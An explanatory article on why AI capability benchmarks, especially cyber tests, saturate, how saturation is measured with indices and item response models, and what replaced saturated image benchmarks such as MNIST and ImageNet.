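# Replacing saturated AI capability benchmarks with larger task sets or with environments that contain a reacting opponent

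## What a capability benchmark measures and what its scores are used for

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, programming, customer service and computer security ("cyber" for short), among other fields. Developers report the scores when they release a model, and governments and customers consult them when deciding how far to trust it. Once the best systems solve nearly every task, their scores are all close to the maximum and are a poor guide to which system is more able, or by how much. The Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) reported that this was happening to cyber tests, and warned that policymakers and corporate security teams were losing a clear way to predict what the models can do.

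The owner of a saturated cyber benchmark can replace it with a larger set of tasks or with an environment in which an opponent reacts to the system being tested. To compare the two options, readers need some knowledge of what goes into a score.

### The parts of a benchmark

A task is a single test with a defined starting point and a defined condition for success. Each of the 40 security puzzles in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has a written description of the goal, a set of starter files and an evaluator, which is a small program that gives 1 if the system submits the right answer and 0 if it does not. Other benchmarks check the state of the environment at the end of the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking system. The system may say that it has booked the flight, but the scoring program checks whether the reservation is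 in the database.

A language model on its own only produces text, so testing what it can do requires a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and a budget. In Cybench, the model writes a command, and the harness runs it on an isolated computer and adds the output to the model's memory, which holds the last few rounds. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of rounds.

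The choice of harness can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 57.5% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. Scores also depend on the computing budget. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at its low effort setting, where it produced 40% less text, and 65.4% at the maximum setting. A score therefore describes a model with a particular harness and budget, and two scores are comparable only if the testers matched these or can account for the difference.

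Finally, a score depends on the number of attempts. Models' results vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks and the tester runs each one ten times. The system solves task A every time, task B nine times, task C three times and task D never. Its average success rate is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0) / 4 = 0.55, or 55%. This is called pass@1, the expected score with one attempt per task. If the tester instead credits every task solved at least once in the ten attempts (pass@10), the score is 75%. If the tester credits only tasks solved all ten times (pass^10), the score is 25%.

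Which of these scores matters depends on how the system will be used. A single success may be enough for someone who can retry freely, while a customer needs a booking system that works every time. Allowing many attempts quickly pushes scores toward the ceiling. If a system has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 30, this is about 96%, so a task the system fails nine times out of ten will usually count as solved. On the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% with one attempt and about 100% with thirty.

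### What people use the scores for

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, call the benchmark score a governance instrument because companies report it in press releases and regulatory filings and the public ranks systems by it. Scores have three main uses, each harmed differently by a ceiling: ranking systems against one another, tracking progress over time, and judging whether a system has reached a dangerous level of ability.

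Ranking systems depends on differences between their scores. A benchmark has discriminative power if it separates systems of different ability by more than its measurement error, which is harder when scores are near the maximum. In spring 2026, some observers concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of that impression to benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum. Newer and harder benchmarks then showed a large gap in the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the comparisons had also used an earlier and weaker version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

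When benchmarks are used to track progress, the main interest is how fast capabilities improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, to help governments prepare. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024; its estimate three months earlier was every eight months. Two later models went well beyond both trends. A score that runs from 0 to 100% cannot keep rising like that. A system that halves its failure rate gains thirty points if it started at 40%, but only two if it started at 96%. Readers who see the two-point gain may well conclude that progress has stalled. Similarly, according to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests missed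 the gains on longer and more complex work.

Benchmarks can also help judge whether a system has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, one of which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Because this ability can't be tested directly in a short time, Anthropic wrote easier proxy tasks that a model with the full ability would do well on. A low score can therefore show that a model is below the threshold, but a high score doesn't show that it has reached it, because the tasks are easier than the job.

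Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 on one such set of tasks, above the threshold of 0.6 that Anthropic had set. Anthropic concluded only that its automated tests could no longer rule out that the model could replace a researcher. It then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey, in which none of the 16 participants believed the model could do the whole job. This is weaker evidence than a test the model fails, and it comes from people who work for the developer. Judgements like this still decide which safeguards a model gets. In the system card for the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and chose its protections accordingly.

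A score near 100% still has some value. If the tasks are sound and the system has not seen the answers, the score is good evidence that the system has the skill, and a later drop would be a sign that something had broken. But the score gives only a lower bound on the system's ability, and someone needs an upper bound to say that a system is still safe.

### Saturation, effective ceiling, headroom and contamination

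A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score near its ceiling and it can no longer reliably separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both conditions and combine score gaps and measurement error into a numerical index. They add that if the benchmark was a valid test of a clearly defined skill, saturation may simply mean that the systems have mastered it.

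The effective ceiling of a benchmark, the highest score a perfect system could get, is often lower than 100%. Some tasks have wrong answer keys or descriptions too vague to act on, so even a perfect system would fail them or pass only by luck. Epoch AI examined CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in real software, and judged about 5% of the task descriptions too vague, so it treats 95% as the maximum. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the effective ceiling. If the best score on such a test is 85%, the headroom is ten points rather than fifteen.

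Faulty tasks can also make a test look much harder than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce published scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the scoring program rejected "96.12" because it required more decimal places. The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive harness.

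Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It happens because models are trained on text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are published. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The only remaining use of a saturated benchmark is to show that a model has the skill being tested, and a high score no longer shows this if the benchmark is contaminated. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition for school students, but says that contamination may have inflated the score. Using recent tasks is a partial defence. Zhang and colleagues took all their tasks from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and nearly half of the tasks appeared after the training cutoffs of all but one of the tested models.

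### Cyber tests with and without an opponent

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer do what its owner did not intend. An attacker looks for such flaws and uses them, and a defender tries to prevent, notice or stop this. In most cyber benchmarks, the AI system plays the attacker. Test designers often add the vulnerability themselves, in which case it is called a planted vulnerability. Other benchmarks, such as CyberGym, reuse flaws that people found in real programs.

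A capture the flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string of characters, the flag. The format comes from human competitions, and it suits automatic scoring because the flag is either right or wrong. Competitions also provide solve times, which indicate how difficult each task is. For the 40 tasks in Cybench, the first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 24 hours and 54 minutes.

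A cyber range is a larger format that simulates a computer network in which multi-step attacks can run safely. AISI's ranges contain several machines with vulnerabilities arranged in a chain, so the attacker has to get through one stage to reach the next. The score is the average number of steps completed out of the maximum. Both formats can be entirely passive, and a static range changes only in response to the attacker's actions.

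It is easy to run together a bigger test, an interactive test and an opposed test. Axios, for instance, sets "static tests" against "realistic environments", a wording that covers several separate changes. Adding tasks to a benchmark, even thousands of them, changes how many situations it samples and perhaps how hard they are, but leaves the nature of each run alone. An interactive environment is one in which the system acts, observes the result and acts again. Cybench already meets that description, although it is a list of puzzles. Zhang and colleagues write each step of a run as

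(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = Execute(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

where *s* is the state of the environment, *a* the action of the tested system and *o* the output that it sees. The right-hand side contains only the previous state and the system's own action. A static range with dozens of machines has the same form.

A reacting opponent adds a second action, *b*ₜ, to that expression. A program, an AI agent or a human team chooses this action after observing what the tested system has done. The opponent might close off a route that the attacker has just found. The difficulty of the test then depends partly on who is defending, so testers who want comparable scores may use a frozen opponent, whose model, instructions and tools stay the same for every system. A reacting opponent also affects retries. Thirty fresh attempts are fair against a passive target, but on a defended network the first failure may alert the defender.

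A benchmark can include a second party that reacts to the tested system but is not an opponent. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service skills, another language model plays the customer and answers whatever the tested system writes, but its role is not to make the system fail.

The case for adding opponents to benchmarks has become more urgent as tests without them have become easier. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from an earlier study, in which people with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones. They gave the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, running 2026 models. It solved every task in under an hour, for less than 20 US dollars in total. They conclude that cyber evaluations should include active defenders, but warn that such tests are much more complex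 and expensive to build and depend on the defenders' skill. Their experiment shows that these tasks had become easy, but it did not compare a defended environment with a set of harder tasks, so it does not establish which is the better replacement.

The choice between larger task sets and reacting opponents matters to anyone with a limited budget. For example, an institute may find that the leading systems solve nearly all of its cyber benchmark and that the next ones will too. It can pay experts to write more tasks, or it can pay for an opponent and a network in which the opponent can work. It needs to know which option would let it rank the next systems, follow their progress and judge how close they are to a dangerous level of ability.

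## How a benchmark loses the power to tell models apart

Before an institute pays to replace a benchmark, it has to establish that the benchmark is saturated. A plateau in scores does not prove this, because scores can stop rising for other reasons. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. There was enough data to sort 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 came close to their highest value early and then barely moved, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump.

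According to Ott and colleagues, a long halt can mean that the technology has stopped improving, that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or that scores have reached its ceiling. Only the last is saturation. The 241 curves that jumped late were also flat before they jumped. Some of the flat curves may also reflect missing data, because only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and the team estimated that its source, the public repository Papers With Code, held about a third of all record-setting results.

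A missing benchmark score does not prove saturation, because developers also leave out benchmarks to save money or for strategic reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Several models score above 90% on MMLU, so saturation is a likely reason.

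Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which models are tested on it. *SimGuide* (2026) compares several ways of describing a user's preferences to an AI system that makes plans. The same benchmark separated the methods in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the three models tested, in three with GPT-4o, and in only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smallest differences disappeared.

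### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated, rather than saturated, when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but still far below the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again when a new kind of model arrives, such as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Akhtar and colleagues do not use human performance as the ceiling, partly because good human baselines are rare and partly because models can still differ from each other after they have all overtaken people.

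Whether two models count as alike depends on measurement error. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample, and a different sample of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that solves a fraction *s* of *n* tasks, it is normally √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with an effective size of *n*^0.5, the square root of the number of tasks. The benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the very large ones to look unsaturated merely because their standard errors were tiny. They then compare the top model, with score *s*₁, to the fifth, with score *s*₅:

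SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^0.5)

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap between the two models' scores, measured in standard errors. The saturation index *S* is 1 if the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when *S* is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

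Suppose the top model scores 98% and the fifth-ranked model 93% on a benchmark of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.0196 and 0.0651, which sum to 0.0847. The effective size is √40, or about 6.3, so the standard error is √(0.0847/6.3), or about 11.6 percentage points. The 5-point gap is 0.43 standard errors, so *R* is 0.43 and *S* is about 0.83, which is high. Now suppose the same two scores come from 1,507 tasks, the size of CyberGym. The effective size rises to 38.8 and the standard error falls to 4.7 points. *R* is then 1.07 and *S* is about 0.32, which is moderate.

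Akhtar and colleagues give these results for five real benchmarks. LiveBench is a mixed test with regularly updated questions, LiveCodeBench covers programming, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level academic questions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Standard error (points) | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
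| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

Other researchers have begun to use the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it with the same settings to seven benchmarks of writing ability.

### Saturation in 60 language benchmarks

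To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current public leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for instance in multilingual testing. The final sample had 60 benchmarks, and 23 researchers recorded the age, size, format and origin of each. Akhtar and colleagues disclose that some members of the coalition behind the study had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

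Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than 60 months old and 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months, but this trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties, age and the number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently. The number of citations did not reliably predict saturation after accounting for age.

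Benchmark designers often keep test questions private so that models cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from this and conclude that designers should not rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, so the comparison may have had too little statistical power to detect a benefit. Even a result with none of the four saturated would occur by chance about 7% of the time if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the rest. The study shows that private benchmarks can saturate, but it provides little evidence about whether they last longer.

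The evidence on answer formats is better. Benchmarks with open-ended answers (31) and those with fixed options (28) had similar ages and similar levels of saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which largely explains the difference. Having experts write the tasks may help. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. But the groups differed in age here too, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison.

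### Problems with the index

The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated matters most to someone thinking of buying one, but it is partly built into the formula. In the worked example, adding tasks lowered *S* from 0.83 to 0.32 although both models' scores stayed the same. Any study that uses this index will therefore tend to find the same pattern. The effect is partly real, because more tasks reduce sampling error, but the 60 benchmarks are not independent evidence that large benchmarks stay useful for longer.

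The choice of *n*^0.5 also has a big effect. With the ordinary standard error, the five-point gap on 1,507 tasks would be 6.7 standard errors, enough to clearly separate the two models, and the index for MATH-500 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.14. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of tasks instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore fairly robust, while the count of 29 out of 60 depends on a setting the researchers chose as a compromise.

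The labels don't match the usual test of statistical significance either. Akhtar and colleagues mention the 95% standard, under which two models are distinguishable if their scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to *S* below about 0.02. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.23 standard errors, yet they describe the benchmark as having strong discriminative power. They are probably right, because the gap is nearly nine standard errors when measured with the ordinary standard error.

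A more basic problem is that the formula does not measure distance from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. Suppose the top model on a 500-task benchmark scores 21% and the fifth scores 20%, so that both fail about four tasks in five. The benchmark's index would be 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, which has the same one-point gap, because standard errors are larger for middling scores than for scores close to 100%. LiveBench is a real case, with an index of 0.99 at scores of about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that such a benchmark is stagnated rather than solved, but their count of 29 includes any benchmark with a high index. An owner who uses the index should check the headroom separately.

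The standard error also leaves out noise from the judge. In many benchmarks, a language model marks the answers, and different judges may favour different systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the systems. To bring that share to 0.75, a tester could use one judge on 77 tasks or two judges on 30 tasks. With one judge, no number of tasks was enough to reach 0.80, because adding tasks reduces sampling error but not the judge's bias. Asking judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of marking each one, removed most of the problem. Capture-the-flag tasks avoid it because they need no judge.

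### Why solved tasks carry so little information

The index counts all tasks equally, but some tasks separate models much better than others. An item response model, a tool that researchers first developed for human exams, describes this by placing models and tasks on one scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each system has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out the formula for the probability that the system solves the task:

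*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

A system has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. In this model, the Fisher information, which is how much a tester can learn about a system's ability from one task, is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the system's chance of solving the task. It is largest when *P* is 50% and the result is hardest to predict.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of solving the task | Information |
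|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

If two systems differ in ability by one unit, then on 40 tasks that match the weaker system's ability, the weaker system solves 20 on average and the stronger one about 29. If the tasks are four units easier, the averages are 39.3 and 39.7. The difference in ability is the same, but the expected scores now differ by less than half a task, and one mistake by the stronger system can reverse the order.

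A task that every system solves adds one point to every score and leaves the differences between the scores unchanged. The results also show little about the task's difficulty, except that it is well below the ability of all the systems. If a benchmark has 1,507 tasks and every leading system solves the same 1,400, only the other 107 can separate those systems. Tasks that no system solves don't separate them either, so making a benchmark as hard as possible does not help. Esposito and Zhang build the same idea into their economic model of benchmarks, in which a task is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current systems and loses value as systems improve beyond that level.

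More flexible statistical models add a second number for each task, its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that high discrimination helps a lot when the task's difficulty is close to the system's ability, but only a little when it is far away. An easy task is therefore poor for comparing strong systems, even if its discrimination is high.

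*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) finds the same pattern in language-model benchmarks. The estimated information was close to zero for a large share of the tasks, especially for the weakest and strongest models. This was partly because the calculation treated each task's estimated difficulty as exact. Most of the near-zero values disappeared when it allowed for uncertainty about the difficulty. A benchmark owner who wants to drop uninformative tasks should therefore not rely on a single estimate of each task's difficulty.

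### Wrong answer keys and contamination

Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a system can earn by answering correctly. If 4 tasks out of 100 have a wrong key, that ceiling is 96%. Label errors have the same effect in image benchmarks such as ImageNet. A system that scores 95% on the faulty test may have failed only one sound task, so its rank depends mostly on how it happened to answer the four bad ones. A system that scores 99% must have matched the wrong key on at least three of them. It may have been lucky, made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or seen the key.

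Faulty tasks can also keep scores well below 100%, as they did on CORE-Bench. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI review which found that many of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. On a leaderboard, these rejections look the same as failures caused by the models' limited ability.

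Item response models can help find faulty tasks. Under the Rasch model, systems that solve one task are more likely to solve any other, so results on each pair of tasks should be positively correlated across systems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flags tasks that break this pattern as probably invalid, such as a task that weak systems pass and strong ones fail. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) cites earlier work that used item response models to find mislabelled, ambiguous and redundant questions. But if all the available systems solve a task, or all of them fail it, its results don't vary and there is no correlation to examine. It is therefore better to look for errors while a benchmark still separates models, or to keep the results of older and weaker systems for this purpose.

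Contamination raises scores and can shrink the gap between systems. Suppose a system can work out 70% of the answers and has also memorised 60% of all the answers, regardless of difficulty. It recalls 60% of the 30% it can't work out, so it scores 88%. A better system that can work out 80%, with the same amount of memorisation, scores 92%, so the gap falls from ten points to four. In general, if both systems have memorised a fraction *c* of the answers, the gap shrinks to (1 − *c*) of its true size. Esposito and Zhang use the same factor in their model to reduce the value of an exposed task. If only the weaker system is contaminated, it scores 88% against the better system's 80%, and the ranking is wrong.

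Esposito and Zhang also argue that contamination affects easy tasks more, because these are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones in more controlled settings. Most of the trustworthy information would then come from the hard tasks, which are already the scarcest. This argument is plausible for exam-style questions but less clear for cyber competitions, where participants often publish solutions to the hard puzzles too.

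### Mastery or an exhausted test

A saturated benchmark shows that models have mastered a skill only if its tasks are sound, cover a clearly defined skill and were new to the models. If a benchmark asks for sums of two-digit numbers and the leading systems get them all right every time, they have mastered that skill and the benchmark has nothing left to measure. Harder sums are needed only to measure a different skill.

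These conditions often don't hold. Ott and colleagues note that some systems scored above human level on language benchmarks by picking up on accidental patterns in the test data, and that this success did not carry over to other data. Even when the tasks are sound, a benchmark may be meant to measure a much wider ability than its tasks cover. A set of 40 security puzzles tests only part of the general ability to break into computer systems, which extends far beyond the hardest puzzle in the set. Systems that solve nearly all 40 have mastered puzzles of this kind and difficulty, but may still differ greatly in the wider ability.

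*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such hidden differences. A team from LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions looked at how models solved easy tasks, rather than whether they did. In each field, the team counted a task as easy if the three best models from the preceding half-year had all solved it. They used an item response model to measure the ability of newer models on the remaining, harder tasks. They then gave a language model pairs of transcripts, the full records of what two systems had done, and had it judge which came from the more capable system. These transcripts showed only correct solutions to easy tasks. The team used the older models for calibration and turned the judgements into predictions of each newer model's ability on the harder tasks.

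Across 16 models and four fields, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In cybersecurity, the figures were 0.26 and 1.39. The baseline was weak because it gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, and new models are usually better. Even so, three other ways of reading the transcripts did not clearly beat it when the team pooled all four fields. Models with identical scores on the easy tasks therefore still differed in ways that predicted their performance on harder ones.

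Some of the useful information was in material that developers may not release. In cybersecurity, hiding the models' reasoning raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75, and hiding their tool use raised it to 0.79. The method also did not improve significantly on the baseline in mathematics or science when the team examined those fields separately. It failed most clearly in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. The judge, calibrated on older models, rated all five of them between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low on the Rasch ability scale, where two units is the difference between a 50% and an 88% chance of solving a task. Transcripts may therefore keep a saturated benchmark useful while new models resemble the old ones, but an institute watching for dangerous capabilities also needs a test that works on models unlike the old ones.

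## How image benchmarks reached their ceiling and what replaced them

Image recognition models have saturated several benchmarks since the 1990s. Some replacements used new images of the same kind and others used different tasks, so the field offers evidence on what each type of replacement achieves.

MNIST, a dataset from 1998, contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. By 2013, neural networks had scored above 99.7%, which means fewer than 30 wrong answers. Some of those answers were probably marked wrong because the test labels were incorrect. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found 15 test images whose labels most human reviewers did not accept.

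MNIST stayed popular anyway because it was small and every machine-learning library supported it. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) therefore designed an equally convenient replacement, *Fashion-MNIST*. It has 70,000 pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten categories, with the same image size, file format and division into training and test images as MNIST, so researchers could switch by changing only the web address from which their program fetched the data. The team also looked at EMNIST, which adds letters to the digits, but its extra categories would have forced users to alter their networks.

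The new images were harder to classify. With the same settings, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST, so its error rate almost quadrupled. Xiao and colleagues did not report results for the deep networks that had saturated MNIST, so their comparison does not show how much more room for improvement Fashion-MNIST left the best systems of 2017. Fashion-MNIST also tested a different skill, since models had to tell shirts from coats instead of reading digits.

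### The ImageNet competition, 2010 to 2017

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted into about 22,000 categories. From 2010, its makers ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules and the first five years. Each test image had one correct label, and a system could name five categories. A system's top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five matched the label.

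Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning errors up to 2014, and the textbook chapter *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers changed some of the categories before 2012 but kept the dataset the same from 2012 to 2014, when the error fell by more than half.

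People compared these results with a human score that came from only two annotators. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed an image beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and asked a person to pick five categories. Untrained people did badly because they did not know which categories existed, so the team relied on trained annotators. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with a 5.1% error rate. The second practised on 100 and labelled 258, with a 12.0% error rate. GoogLeNet's error rate on the first annotator's images was 6.8%.

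The "human level" error rate of 5.1% was thus that of one well-practised person. Many of that person's mistakes had little to do with eyesight. About 37% came from confusing similar categories, such as the dataset's more than 120 dog breeds, and 24% from not realising that the right category was on the list.

In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their system had an error of 4.94%, which they believed was the first published result to beat the human figure of 5.1%. The difference was 0.16 points, while the standard error of the human figure, measured on 1,500 images, is about 0.6 points. The researchers warned that the result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

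The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* attributes this to the winning error, which had dropped below 2.5% and left little more to achieve. The contest had enough test images to distinguish the top systems. With 100,000 images, the number used in 2014, two systems with errors near 2.25% would differ significantly at a gap of only about 0.13 points. It was less clear what such a gap would mean, because in 2014 about a quarter of GoogLeNet's errors in the 1,500-image sample had come from pictures with several objects, where the label named only one.

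In an experiment reported in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers judged whether a network's supposed mistakes were acceptable answers. Based on their judgments, the network's top-5 error fell from 6.44% to 1.94%, or to 1.37% with a slightly different procedure. The paper concludes that ImageNet was almost solved by this measure.

### New images of the same kind

After the ImageNet competition ended, researchers kept reporting scores on its 50,000 public validation images, usually as top-1 accuracy, which allows a system one guess per image. Because researchers had worked on the same images for a decade, the gains might have come from fitting models to them.

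For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They again took photographs from Flickr, with similar upload dates, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. They then ran more than 60 models on 10,000 of the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models, and the best one dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's drop in top-5 accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress.

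The order of the models hardly changed, however. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, so later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. If tuning had overfitted the models to the old images, the later ones should have lost the most, because they followed more years of tuning. Chance could not explain the drop either, because 10,000 images measure accuracy to within about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the progress was real and that their images were probably a little harder. They could not rule out that tuning had inflated all the scores by the same amount.

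Their follow-up experiment supports the difficulty explanation. For each candidate image, they recorded the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the intended category, which they called its selection frequency. They then built three test sets from the same pool and removed mislabelled images from each.

| Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
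| 0.73 | −11.8 |
| 0.85 | −3.2 |
| 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of images moved scores by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The main result came from the first of these sets, whose average frequency was closest to the original images' 0.71. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports that later researchers traced the drop to a statistical bias that the replication had accidentally introduced.

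Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the order survived. It resembles an item response model. Each network has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Harder images raise *μ* and lower every network's score, but the network with the higher *s* still comes first. The team presents this as an illustration rather than the true explanation.

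The new test set therefore showed whether models had overfit, but it was a weak replacement for the old one. It left more room for improvement only because its images were unintentionally harder, and it spread the models' scores only about a tenth further apart. If the new images had been exactly as difficult as the old ones, the scores would not have changed.

### New labels for the old images

Beyer and colleagues relabeled the same images. The original labels came from searching the internet for a category and then asking people whether each picture showed it. A worker who sees only the word "quill" may accept a picture of a feather boa. Beyer and colleagues instead used six image models to propose an average of 7.4 labels per image, including the original one. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers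 judged the proposed labels, seeing up to eight labels at once. The team then combined the votes, adjusting for each worker's error rate.

This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left. A model's answer now counted as correct if it matched any of the image's labels.

Under this rule, the original labels scored 90.02%, while two recent models scored 90.55% and 90.54%. Labels that are less accurate than the models they are used to score cannot rank those models reliably. Measured with the new labels, recent gains were also smaller than they had seemed. Among the weaker half of the models, a one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

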